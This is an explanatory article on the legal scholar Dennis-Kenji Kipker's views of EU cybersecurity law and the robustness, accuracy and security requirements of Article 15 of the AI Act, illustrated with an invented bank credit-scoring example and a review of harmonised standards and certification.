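# Dennis-Kenji Kipker on cybersecurity and robustness requirements for AI systems

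## Kipker's view of cybersecurity as a general legal duty

Dennis-Kenji Kipker is a German legal scholar who works on IT security law, which requires public bodies and companies to protect computer systems against failure and attack. The field expanded in 2024, when the European Union adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses or product categories that the Act subjects to mandatory requirements, to be accurate, robust and secure. Kipker treats AI security as part of a much broader duty of cybersecurity that, in his account, now applies to all businesses.

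### Career and roles

Kipker studied law and computer science. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, he has been honorary professor of IT security law at Hochschule Bremen, a university of applied sciences, since 2021, and he founded the cyberintelligence.institute in Frankfurt and is its scientific director. He came to IT security law through work on civil liberties. His 2016 doctoral thesis was on the law of surveillance technology, and the early entries in his *Verzeichnis der Veröffentlichungen* (2022), a list of his publications, are largely about data protection, police body cameras and state spyware.

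He has been editor-in-chief of the Springer journal *International Cybersecurity Law Review* since 2020, according to Hochschule Bremen's staff page. He also advises the German government and the European Commission on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm reuschlaw's profile, *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 90. Sitzung* (2024) lists him among the experts at a November 2024 hearing on cybersecurity law, and he also gave the parliament written evidence in January 2023 and November 2025. Some of his other roles are commercial and in the market he comments on. He is of counsel to reuschlaw and has a role at the company CERTAVO. He also sits on the advisory boards of NordVPN, a Nord Security brand, and the security company Myra, according to KuppingerCole and Myra Security's *Dennis-Kenji Kipker joins the Myra Advisory Board* (2024).

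Little of Kipker's scholarly work is about AI. The second edition of the legal handbook he edits, *Cybersecurity* (2023), has more than 1,100 pages, of which about five cover information security and AI and about nine cover the regulation of AI systems. In 2020 he wrote two chapters with Sven Müller, one on protective measures, for a handbook on AI law, and one on AI in data security. In 2021 he wrote a chapter on cybersecurity and AI compliance in China. His chapter in Ebers and Steinrötter's *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Robotik im IT-Sicherheitsrecht* (2021), a volume on AI and robots in IT security law, compares national IT security laws. Eike Ekrot and Christopher Philipp, who also write for his handbook, wrote that volume's chapter on what German law requires of AI systems.

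### How the duty grew

Kipker (2024) outlines his general view most fully in the slides for *Quo vadis, Cybersecurity?*, a keynote for DFN-CERT, the computer emergency team of Germany's research network. He begins the legal history with critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, hospitals and other services whose failure would endanger supply or public safety. Germany's first IT Security Act of 2015 and the EU's first directive on network security of 2016 belong to this stage. Everyone else was mainly subject to general clauses, which are legal rules worded in open terms such as "appropriate". Kipker gave the stage of general clauses the heading "Cybersecurity without cybersecurity?!".

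The change came with NIS 2 (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), which requires organisations in listed sectors to manage cyber risks and report incidents. The older German rules covered a company only if it was important for supply. NIS 2 usually covers any organisation that belongs to one of eighteen sectors and is at least medium-sized, which Kipker's slides define as having at least 50 employees and more than 10 million euros in turnover or balance sheet total. Some organisations are covered whatever their size, for instance because their failure would create a systemic risk. A food producer or machine builder with 60 employees can therefore have cybersecurity duties even though nobody depends on it for water or electricity. Kipker expected the largest growth in this group. The subtitle of his journal article *Die Evolution des Cybersecurity-Rechts* (2023) summarises the development as one from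 the nuclear power plant to the electric toothbrush.

The toothbrush falls under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The act was still a draft when Kipker spoke. He called it the "spider in the web" because it is linked to NIS 2, the AI Act, the rules on certification and the EU's machinery regulation.

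Towards the end of the talk, Kipker divided the field into three areas. *Averting danger* means protecting critical infrastructure, a task the state leads. *Compliance* means that businesses may develop, make and sell only secure products, subject to market access rules and market surveillance authorities. *Cybercrime* covers defence against digital offences, including industrial espionage, and makes prevention part of a company's internal security. Kipker did not place AI in this scheme, but all three areas could apply to it. An AI system that helps run a waterworks would raise a question of averting danger, the sale of that system a question of compliance, and a fraudster's use of a chatbot a question of cybercrime.

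The scheme is less precise than it looks. In it, Kipker describes compliance purely as a matter of product safety, but a few slides earlier he used the same word for NIS 2, which regulates organisations. The scheme works better as a sketch of who has an interest in cybersecurity (the state, the market, the individual company) than as a classification of laws.

AI appears only in passing. The AI Act is in two lists of laws that interact with the CRA and NIS 2, and one line on risk management under the German NIS 2 bill mentions AI tools as a cheaper way to fend off attacks. In February 2024, Kipker thus placed AI within cybersecurity law but did not work out what that law requires of it.

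Kipker forecast that the new rules would cover about 30,000 more organisations, which he called a very cautious estimate, and add about 1.65 billion euros a year in compliance costs. If the newly covered organisations bore all of that cost, it would average about 55,000 euros each a year. He also cited an impact assessment in which the Commission expected security budgets to rise by 22% in newly covered companies and 12% in those already covered. He found the measures themselves unsurprising, as the main change was in who had to take them.

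The estimate of how many companies NIS 2 would reach has held up well. VATM's *Bundestag hearing on the proposed NIS2 legislation* (2025), a statement by a German telecommunications association, put the number in Germany at approximately 29,000. Kipker expected the German implementing law at the end of 2024, already after the EU's deadline of 17 October that year, but the parliament passed it only on 13 November 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025). His prediction that 2024 would begin a run of "cybersecurity years", with at least the impact that the EU's data protection regulation had in 2018, was therefore early for Germany. The cost figure is harder to judge because it predates the final law.

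### What the four laws regulate

Kipker's web has four strands that matter for AI. They attach to different things, and a company can meet several of them at once.

| Law | What it regulates | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| NIS 2 | How organisations manage cyber risks and report incidents | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, through national law |
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | The security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network | Manufacturers, and to a lesser degree importers and distributors |
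| Cybersecurity Act (CSA), Regulation (EU) 2019/881 | The EU framework for cybersecurity certificates | Companies that seek a certificate, by choice unless another law makes it compulsory |
| AI Act | AI systems, according to risk | Chiefly providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work |

The CRA is the broadest of these for products. BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes it as the first European regulation to set a minimum level of security for all connected products on the EU market, from cheap consumer goods to industrial systems. Its main duties apply only from 11 December 2027, according to *Ensuring Cyber Resilience* (2025), a presentation by the German testing company TÜV SÜD.

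The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives the example of recruiting software that uses machine learning to evaluate job applications, runs on a cloud platform and exchanges data with company databases. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk. Taylor Wessing also counts it as a product with digital elements, so the CRA applies too. Without a rule to coordinate the two laws, the provider would have to prove the security of the same software twice.

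Under Article 12 of the CRA, software that meets the CRA's essential security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The provider then goes through a single conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law, usually the one set out in the AI Act. For certain important or critical products, the CRA's procedure keeps priority on security. The AI Act always governs accuracy and robustness, so a provider whose software is well defended against intruders may still have to show that it copes with errors and unexpected conditions. The CRA does not cover AI systems that have no data connection to any device or network.

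Certificates under the CSA have mostly been voluntary, but Taylor Wessing points out that the CRA makes them partly mandatory for critical products. NIS 2 concerns the customer, so an energy company that uses the recruiting software has to include it in the risk management of its own systems, regardless of what the provider has already proved.

Kipker's image fits the product rules in the CRA and the AI Act well, because meeting one law's requirements counts under the other. The image fits NIS 2 less well, because an organisation that uses a secure product still has its own duties to meet.

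### One duty or too many?

The slides urge the audience to look at the protection of digital infrastructure as a whole, and leave most of the argument for doing so to the speaker. Kipker gives parts of it elsewhere. In the preface to his handbook he points to supply chains: a company depends on components from abroad, and somebody has to ensure that they contain no weaknesses. Kipker (2023), in *Cybersicherheit*, his written evidence to the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs, adds that security is rarely an end in itself. It protects whatever runs on the system, from private interests up to critical infrastructure, and for that reason nobody can always tell in advance how much damage an unrepaired flaw will do. (He was discussing flaws that state agencies keep secret for their own use, but the point carries over.)

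Together, these points make a good case against regulating operators alone. A hospital that runs its network as carefully as NIS 2 requires still cannot repair a flaw in the diagnostic software it has bought. Only the manufacturer can do that, and a product law is needed to make it responsible. Regulating manufacturers alone would not be enough either, because a secure product is of little use in a network that nobody maintains. The argument seems, if anything, stronger for AI, because many deployers buy systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

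However, Kipker has argued at length for a narrow concept of cybersecurity. In the same evidence, he asked for it to be limited to technical and organisational measures, mainly preventive, that keep IT systems working without error. He criticised the federal government for classing the fight against online hate crime and child abuse images as cybersecurity, and he wanted digital counterattacks excluded too. This narrow concept is compatible with a duty that binds many parties, because it only limits what they must do. It is harder to reconcile with his institute's self-description, attached to the evidence he gave on a critical infrastructure bill in November 2025. That text presents cybersecurity as a task for all of society that protects common European values, which is close to the kind of broad use of the term he had objected to.

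The phrase "working without error" in Kipker's definition is closer to what the AI Act calls robustness than to what it calls cybersecurity, which concerns outsiders exploiting a system's weaknesses. Under his definition, the two would largely coincide. The 2023 evidence does not discuss this overlap. Its only substantive remark on AI is that the revision of EU product liability law rightly extends to new technologies such as AI and to faulty software updates.

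The main objection to a web of this kind comes from business associations, which say that companies end up doing the same work several times. DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, complains that the AI Act, the CRA, NIS 2 and several other digital laws partly overlap, which leads to redundant requirements and heavy documentation. *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025), a paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, gives the example that NIS 2 and the CRA both require incident reports, so one event can set off two procedures. The associations' members pay for compliance, so they have an interest in complaining. But the reporting example is specific, and Article 12 of the CRA doesn't address it because that article covers only products that are also high-risk AI systems.

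There appears to be no direct reply from Kipker to these two papers, but he had already conceded much of their point. In the title of a 2019 article, he wrote that the relationship between the CSA and the EU's general framework for product law needed clarifying. In his 2023 evidence to the Bundestag, he said that European and German digital law contained more and more contradictions and in some cases gave two authorities the same task. He also warned of sprawling bureaucracy in the plans for a German law on the physical protection of critical infrastructure, and said the law should only fill gaps in existing statutes.

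Kipker disagrees with the associations about the solution, or at least about where to start. They ask for fewer and better aligned obligations. He asks first for an agreed concept of cybersecurity, from which each authority's tasks would follow. He also sees horizontal rules such as the CRA as a remedy for fragmentation because they can replace separate rules for each type of product. That is a reasonable answer where a horizontal law does replace the others, as it mostly does in the recruiting example. The associations' objection still holds where the new law adds to existing rules, as with incident reports.

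Lawmakers have since taken up the complaint. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, a comment for journalists, Kipker (2025) said the package aims to cut redundant rules and compliance work, especially for small and medium-sized companies. His example was the merger of several data laws, not the security laws. Bitkom had wanted the CSA to expand from a law on certificates into one that coordinates the other laws. The European Commission's *Cybersicherheitsverordnung 2* (2026), proposed on 20 January 2026, would replace the CSA and cover the EU's cybersecurity agency, certification and supply chain security.

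## Does Article 15 of the AI Act say clearly enough what is required?

Kipker has commented on the AI Act as a whole, but he appears not to have commented on the wording of Article 15. His main comments are in The Paypers' *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker explains why European AI regulation falls short*, an interview with a Dutch news service for the payments industry. The undated interview evidently took place around Cyberevolution, a security conference in December 2024. In his view, no country had taken a "holistic approach" to the safety and security of AI before the EU passed the AI Act, which he saw as the latest extension of almost ten years of European cybersecurity regulation. He also described the Act as a form of compliance and risk management, like that for earlier technologies.

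The headline is misleading, because Kipker mostly defends European regulation in his answers. The only gap he names in the AI Act is data privacy, which other laws cover. He is more critical of companies, and said that fewer than half of institutions in Germany have an AI policy.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, also presents the law as the first of its kind. China has had binding rules for generative AI services since August 2023, so the claim depends on the word "holistic". That word overstates how much the law covers on security. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 55 adds a security duty for the most capable general-purpose models, so a system that recommends films, for example, is covered by neither.

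### What Articles 15 and 55 require

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the article's five paragraphs in full. The first sets out the general rule that providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph sets no deadline, and it mentions accuracy and robustness by name but not cybersecurity. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

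Paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup systems. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become input for later operations.

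Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, meaning resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they include measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". Recital 76, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers the IT infrastructure on which the system runs. The word "appropriate" occurs six times in Article 15.

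Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models (including through simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to activemind.legal's *Article 55*. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* notes.

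Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* whether "adequate" means less than "appropriate". In ordinary English, "adequate" suggests a minimum and "appropriate" the right level for a situation. But the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both. Since all language versions of an EU law have equal authority, this is a strong reason to give the two terms the same meaning.

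The larger difference is that Article 55 contains no robustness requirement. The provider of a large language model must defend it against attackers, but has no duty to make it cope with noisy or unfamiliar data. A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model must deal with that problem itself under Article 15.

### An invented example: a bank's credit score

Suppose a bank develops its own system for scoring loan applicants, which makes it both provider and deployer. Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* includes a very similar system among its examples. The bank's duties begin on 2 December 2027, the new date that Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

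The bank tests the system on 10,000 old loans, of which borrowers failed to repay 1,000. The system identifies 600 of these defaults and correctly approves 8,600 of the 9,000 good loans. It is therefore right in 9,200 cases, and the bank declares an accuracy of 92% under paragraph 3. This figure is correct but not very informative, because a rule that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time. The bank could instead have declared that the system catches 60% of defaults, which sounds much worse. Paragraph 3 does not specify which metric is "relevant".

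A year later, without any attack on the system, a recession changes how people earn and spend, and accuracy falls to 85%. The drop falls under paragraph 1, because performance has to stay consistent, and paragraph 4, because the system's environment has changed. The accuracy figure in the instructions is also out of date. If the system keeps learning from new loans, there may be a feedback loop too, because the bank finds out only whether the people it approved repay. Applicants whom the system wrongly rejects never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

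Then a dishonest loan broker discovers that moving a rent payment to another account and rounding a few sums turns a rejection into an approval, although the applicant's finances have not changed. This is a manipulated input under paragraph 5. Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether such a weakness is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if rules written by human experts replaced the AI model. The broker's trick would probably stop working. A forged payslip would still work, so the weakness it exploits is not specific to AI.

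The three events are fairly easy to assign to paragraphs. But no paragraph specifies how far accuracy may fall or how many manipulated applications the bank's system may let through.

### Kipker's banking examples

The examples in Kipker's interview fit the legal text less well. He said financial institutions often work with high-risk AI, particularly in customer data analysis, fraud detection and algorithmic trading. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list in Annex III is exhaustive. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, but expressly exempts those that detect financial fraud.

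Under the draft guidelines, the exemption applies if fraud detection is the main intended use, even when the results are later used in a credit assessment. A tool that looks for forged payslips would therefore be exempt. However, the law firm William Fry points out in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* that there is no such exemption for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

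Algorithmic trading is not on the list. It doesn't evaluate a person, and the European Commission does not even treat access to securities or margin trading as an essential service. Customer data analysis falls under point 5(b) if it is used to assess customers' creditworthiness, but not if it is used to sort them for marketing.

The guidelines appeared in May 2026, long after the interview, but the Act already contained the fraud exemption. Kipker may have meant "high-risk" in the everyday sense. In that sense he has a point, because fraudsters have an incentive to deceive a fraud detection system. Article 15(5) does not apply to such a system, and the bank's duty to secure it comes from other laws, such as DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms.

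Kipker also said that a natural person must always make the final decision in critical cases, such as closing a bank account or approving a credit line. Article 14 of the AI Act is less strict. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them, but it does not require a person to make every decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, comes closer to his rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human step in. The AI Act leaves these rights untouched, according to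 recital 10 of the official German text, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024).

A bank can therefore automate some credit decisions, as long as it offers human review. But it can't rely on a purely formal sign-off. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Kipker's rule is sensible advice for a cautious bank, but it overstates what these two provisions require.

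It would also do little for security. A loan officer who receives the broker's altered application sees ordinary account data. Nolte and colleagues note that such manipulations are often hard or impossible for people to detect, so the system and the checks around it have to provide the protection.

### Which terms are unclear

According to Nolte and colleagues, robustness concerns unintentional disturbances, such as the recession in the example, and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones, such as the broker's trick. Machine learning researchers make a similar distinction between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness, but they use the word "robustness" for both.

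EU law already had a broader definition of cybersecurity. The definition in the Cybersecurity Act covers accidental causes as well as attacks, yet the AI Act accepts certificates under that act as evidence of cybersecurity. Kipker's own definition from 2023, keeping IT systems working without error, is closer to the older meaning. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines still placed resilience to attack under technical robustness, and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity only in its 2021 draft of the AI Act.

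Dividing the two by cause is clear on paper but harder in practice. A bank that sees its accuracy fall does not know at first whether the economy or a group of fraudsters is responsible. Other terms are open too:

| Wording in Article 15 | What is unclear | Reading that Nolte and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" | Whether robustness has to be sufficient or the best achievable | The second phrase specifies the first, within the limits of the state of the art and an acceptable remaining risk |
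| "Consistently" | How much performance may vary over time | Low variance in a metric could count as consistent, but the permitted amount depends on context |
| "Accuracy" | Which metric to use, and what role it plays in measuring robustness | The provider chooses, and standards should guide the choice |
| "Model flaws" | Whether the term means programming errors or something wider | Flaws that allow someone to exploit weaknesses specific to AI |
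| "Technical solutions" in paragraph 5 | Whether security also requires organisational measures, which only paragraph 4 mentions | Open, though deployers must take such measures under Article 26 |

Accuracy is the most important of these. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on disturbed data. If the bank's system falls from 92% to 80%, the gap is 12 percentage points. The gap might be smaller with another metric, and a provider could choose the metric that makes its system look most robust. Researchers also disagree about whether greater robustness has to make a model less accurate. If so, a provider has to decide whether robustness or accuracy matters more.

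Nolte and colleagues' analysis is weaker on the level of security required. They infer a slightly lower standard for security than for robustness, because robust systems must be "as resilient as possible" and secure ones only "resilient". They suggest that providers have less control over attackers than over faults. The inference relies heavily on a small difference in wording, especially as paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of both.

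They ask the standards bodies and the Commission to turn the vague terms into technical requirements, to define levels of robustness, cybersecurity and consistency, and to set rules for evaluating whole systems as well as their components. They also want guidance on organisational security measures and on feedback loops in systems that no longer learn. They propose no thresholds and acknowledge that there are no data yet on how hard the requirements are to implement.

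### The case for open wording

Article 15 has to cover credit scoring, medical devices and the control of water supplies. An accuracy of 92% might be good for credit scoring and intolerable for the other two. A number in the Act would also have tied the requirement to the state of the art in 2024, whereas an "appropriate" level can rise as defences improve.

Lawyers have methods for making such terms concrete. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies them to the voluntary code for general-purpose models, which also contains open terms such as "appropriate resources". It considers each term's ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, and then proportionality, the principle that a burden must not exceed what the aim requires. The results include priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. But the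 paper covers who in a company is responsible for which risks, and a checklist suits that question better than it suits a model's resistance to manipulation.

The best argument for flexibility on cybersecurity comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023). Its guiding principles, which predate the final text of the Act, apply the requirement to the AI system as a whole, start from a security risk assessment, and combine established security practice with controls specific to AI. A system can therefore comply even if its model has weaknesses, as long as other measures reduce the risk effectively. For example, the bank could check income with the employer or limit how often a broker may resubmit an application, and a fixed test of the model alone would not cover these safeguards.

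Nolte and colleagues put more emphasis on individual components, reading the final wording of paragraph 5 as requiring a separate assessment of each one, followed by an overall result. The two approaches are compatible if the component tests inform the risk assessment and no single weak result decides the outcome.

The Joint Research Centre also warned that some high-risk systems based on emerging AI technologies might not be able to comply at all. If so, however vague the word "appropriate" is, it sets a minimum standard that good paperwork alone cannot meet.

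### Judging "appropriate" without agreed measurements

The disagreement is about whether an authority can decide what is appropriate before anyone has agreed on how to measure it. In clear cases it can, since a bank that never tested its system, or ignored the fall in accuracy for a year, would be in breach on any reading. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns some of the article's requirements into yes-or-no checks of this kind, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests.

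Such checks identify careless providers, but they do not show whether the test results are good enough. Suppose the bank noticed the fall to 85% at once, investigated it and decided to keep the system running. One national authority might accept that and another might not, and Article 15 gives neither a figure to apply. The problem is worse for manipulated inputs, because attackers adapt to each new defence, so a good result against last year's attacks may say little about how well the system resists new ones.

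Kipker's comparison with earlier technologies therefore applies more to the procedure than to the result. Assessing risks, documenting tests and monitoring a product are familiar tasks. But an inspector of pressure vessels also knows what pressure a vessel has to withstand, and there is no equivalent figure for a credit-scoring model under attack. Article 15 is more specific than the general clauses that Kipker summed up as "Cybersecurity without cybersecurity?!", since it names the kinds of attack that providers have to consider, but it describes the required level of protection only in general terms.

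## Can standards and certificates make the requirements specific?

Since 2016, long before the AI Act, Kipker has published on "indeterminate legal terms", the German lawyers' name for the open wording in general clauses. He accepts such terms in principle, because legislators cannot settle every technical detail in advance, and courts and authorities can reinterpret a term faster than a parliament can pass a new law. In his view, the detail has to come from technical standards.

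### The waterworks and the Navigator

Kipker and Müller (2017), in *Der Mensch an der Schnittstelle zur Technik*, illustrate the difficulty with a man who has looked after the water at a small waterworks for 20 years. (Sven Müller is an engineer at VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering.) A new law brings the waterworks just within the rules on critical infrastructure, and his employer makes him IT security officer as well. First he has to find the law, which in Germany is spread over at least eleven statutes. Then he has to apply it, and the main provision requires "appropriate" precautions that reflect the state of the art. He can't find out from a law book which precautions those are, because that is an engineering question.

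The two speakers refer him to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to keep recording new threats and to keep its defences up to date. German law distinguishes three levels of technology: the generally accepted rules, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. An organisation that follows the standard should stay at the middle level, the state of the art. Kipker and Müller also warn that a measure can meet the state of the art when a company introduces it and fall short some years later, although neither the measure nor the law has changed, and this matters for AI too.

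The IT-Security Navigator, a free online database, was meant to do this matching for everybody. According to Kipker, Harner and Müller (2018), in *Praxishilfe in der Umsetzung von Informationssicherheit durch den IT-Security-Navigator*, the team first collected several hundred European, federal and state laws that bear on IT security in critical sectors, and sorted them by category, legislator and relevance to the user. It then listed the indeterminate terms in these laws and worked out with VDE's standards committees which technical standards could make each term specific. Kipker was responsible for the laws and Müller for the standards. Müller (2018), in *Cybersecurity in Deutschland, in Europa und im internationalen Bereich durch technische Realisierung*, put the number of standards at 313.

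The project was aimed at small and medium-sized companies without engineers or lawyers of their own, and was presented as a reliable first aid to decision-making. That description is fair as long as "first" is taken to mean a starting point. A link in the Navigator records the opinion of experts that a standard fits a clause. It does not bind a court or an authority, and it does not show a waterworks which of several suitable standards is enough.

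Kipker has a similar role at CERT@VDE, which VDE describes as the first platform in Germany for coordinating IT security among industrial automation companies. reuschlaw lists him as the platform's legal advisor. In slides, Müller advertises the platform's recommended practices as helping to meet terms such as "state of the art", and its documentation as evidence if something goes wrong. Kipker, who has confidence in standards, thus has long-standing ties to an association that helps write them.

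He appears to have published nothing since 2023 on standards or certificates for AI, so it is an inference from his general position, though a fairly safe one, that he would want standards to fill in the details of Article 15. A third edition of his handbook, which has chapters on the state of the art and on standardisation, was due around October 2026, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

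His and Müller's example carries over to AI less well than the principle. The closest AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001 is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to slides by the German standards institute DIN (2024), the EU decided early on that it did not fit the AI Act, which needs standards for products. The bank from the earlier example could have an excellent routine for reviewing threats and still use a scoring model that any loan broker can fool. The Act also needs requirements that an authority can measure and enforce, but ISO/IEC 42001 collects good practice. It treats risk as uncertainty, while the Act needs risk measured as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability.

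### How a standard acquires legal effect

The AI Act gives standards a firmer status than the Navigator could. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards for particular legal requirements. For the AI Act, the main recipients are CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee on AI drafts the text. Experts take part through national bodies such as DIN, whose committees also work out each country's position.
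3. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if it is satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised".
4. A provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity: authorities take its system to meet the requirements that the standard covers.
5. The provider, or in some cases an outside body, carries out the conformity assessment. If the result is positive, the provider can affix the CE mark and sell or use the system.

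Following a standard is voluntary. In *AI standardisation*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the presumption of conformity applies towards market surveillance authorities and in liability cases. A provider that prefers its own methods has to show that they achieve what the law demands, which is harder when the law only demands something "appropriate". In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

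The assessment in the fifth step is less strict than it sounds. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, an outside body examines a system mainly where other product law already requires this, as with many medical devices, and in some cases of biometric identification. For credit scoring, the Act requires only internal control, so the bank assesses its own system and nobody else has to examine it before the bank uses it. A vague standard would therefore leave the bank to decide how many manipulated applications are too many.

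### Two shortcuts for cybersecurity

A provider has two other ways to prove compliance, but only with the cybersecurity requirement. The first is a certificate or statement of conformity under a CSA scheme. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system with either document counts as meeting that requirement as far as the document covers it.

This route requires a suitable certification scheme. Some months after the CSA came into force in June 2019, CERT@VDE announced an article by Kipker on this subject and noted that public discussion had gone quiet, but that work on the first schemes might well be going on in the background. In its 2026 proposal for a new CSA, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates*, the Commission names the stalled implementation of the certification framework as one of four main problems. It wants to develop schemes faster, maintain them better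 and extend them to more subjects.

One of those subjects is the "cyber posture" of a whole organisation, as the law firm SZA's *Update zur Cybersicherheit* (2026) explains. Certifying this would mostly help companies comply with NIS 2, since a certificate for the bank as an organisation is little evidence about its scoring model. A second change matters more for AI, as a certificate could prove compliance with other EU laws only if a third party had issued it. A provider's own statement would no longer be enough. The proposal was still going through the legislative procedure in August 2026.

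The other shortcut is Article 12 of the CRA, which lets providers use one proof of security for both the CRA and the AI Act. Recital 77 of the AI Act adds two conditions. The provider has to demonstrate in its EU declaration of conformity that the system achieves the required level of security. The risk assessment should also consider weaknesses specific to AI, such as manipulated training data, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights, so an ordinary software security check is not enough.

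The CRA reduces paperwork but does not remove the vagueness. Its basic requirement, an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", is another general clause that relies on harmonised standards to make it specific. The CRA also applies only to products placed on the market, so a software company that sells a credit-scoring system can use this route, but a bank that builds one purely for its own use probably can't.

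Neither shortcut covers accuracy or robustness, so the bank might be able to use a certificate to show that it has dealt with the dishonest broker, but not the recession. For the recession, it needs to follow a harmonised standard or provide its own justification.

### Late standards and a later deadline

The standards are behind schedule. In *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a Fraunhofer white paper written before the Act was adopted, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues expected many of them to be final in 2025. In May 2025, Bitkom complained in *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* that the work was too slow to produce usable standards in time, and asked for longer deadlines.

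The Digital Omnibus has since moved the start of the duties for credit scoring and the other Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The main duties of the CRA also start in December 2027, so many software companies will now have to prepare for both laws at once.

It is unclear whether the standard on AI cybersecurity will be finished and cited by then. The European Commission's undated Q&A page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes in the future tense how harmonised standards will help providers. Even a standard that appears in mid-2027 would leave a bank only a few months to test its system, repair it and document the result. Without a standard, the duties would still apply, and providers would have to interpret "appropriate" on their own.

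### Who should write the tests?

Lateness might be forgivable if the result were good. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, doubts that it will be. Federica Casarosa, of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, argues that security standards have to be comprehensive, transparent, trustworthy and up to date, and that the AI Act secures none of this. (She had already criticised the first draft in 2022, in the journal that Kipker edits.)

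Casarosa points out that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has only a seat on an advisory forum, although the European Parliament had wanted to give it a direct line to the board that oversees the Act. CEN and CENELEC sit on the same forum. The Commission consults the forum about its requests for standards, so the two bodies advise on requests they will then receive. Casarosa asks whether this gives them too much influence over how the standards are drafted, and leaves the question open.

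Casarosa's sharpest criticism is of the fallback in Article 41, which lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" if there are no harmonised standards. The Commission has to consult the advisory forum but can then decide the content alone, and she finds no timetable for revising the specifications. The missing timetable is a serious gap because defences age quickly, as Kipker and Müller pointed out in 2017. Her criticism counts less against the standards bodies, since she describes the fallback as far less open than the normal process for European standards. She also claims that Article 15 considers only the training of a model and overlooks attacks on systems already in use, but this does not fit the final text, which lists deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

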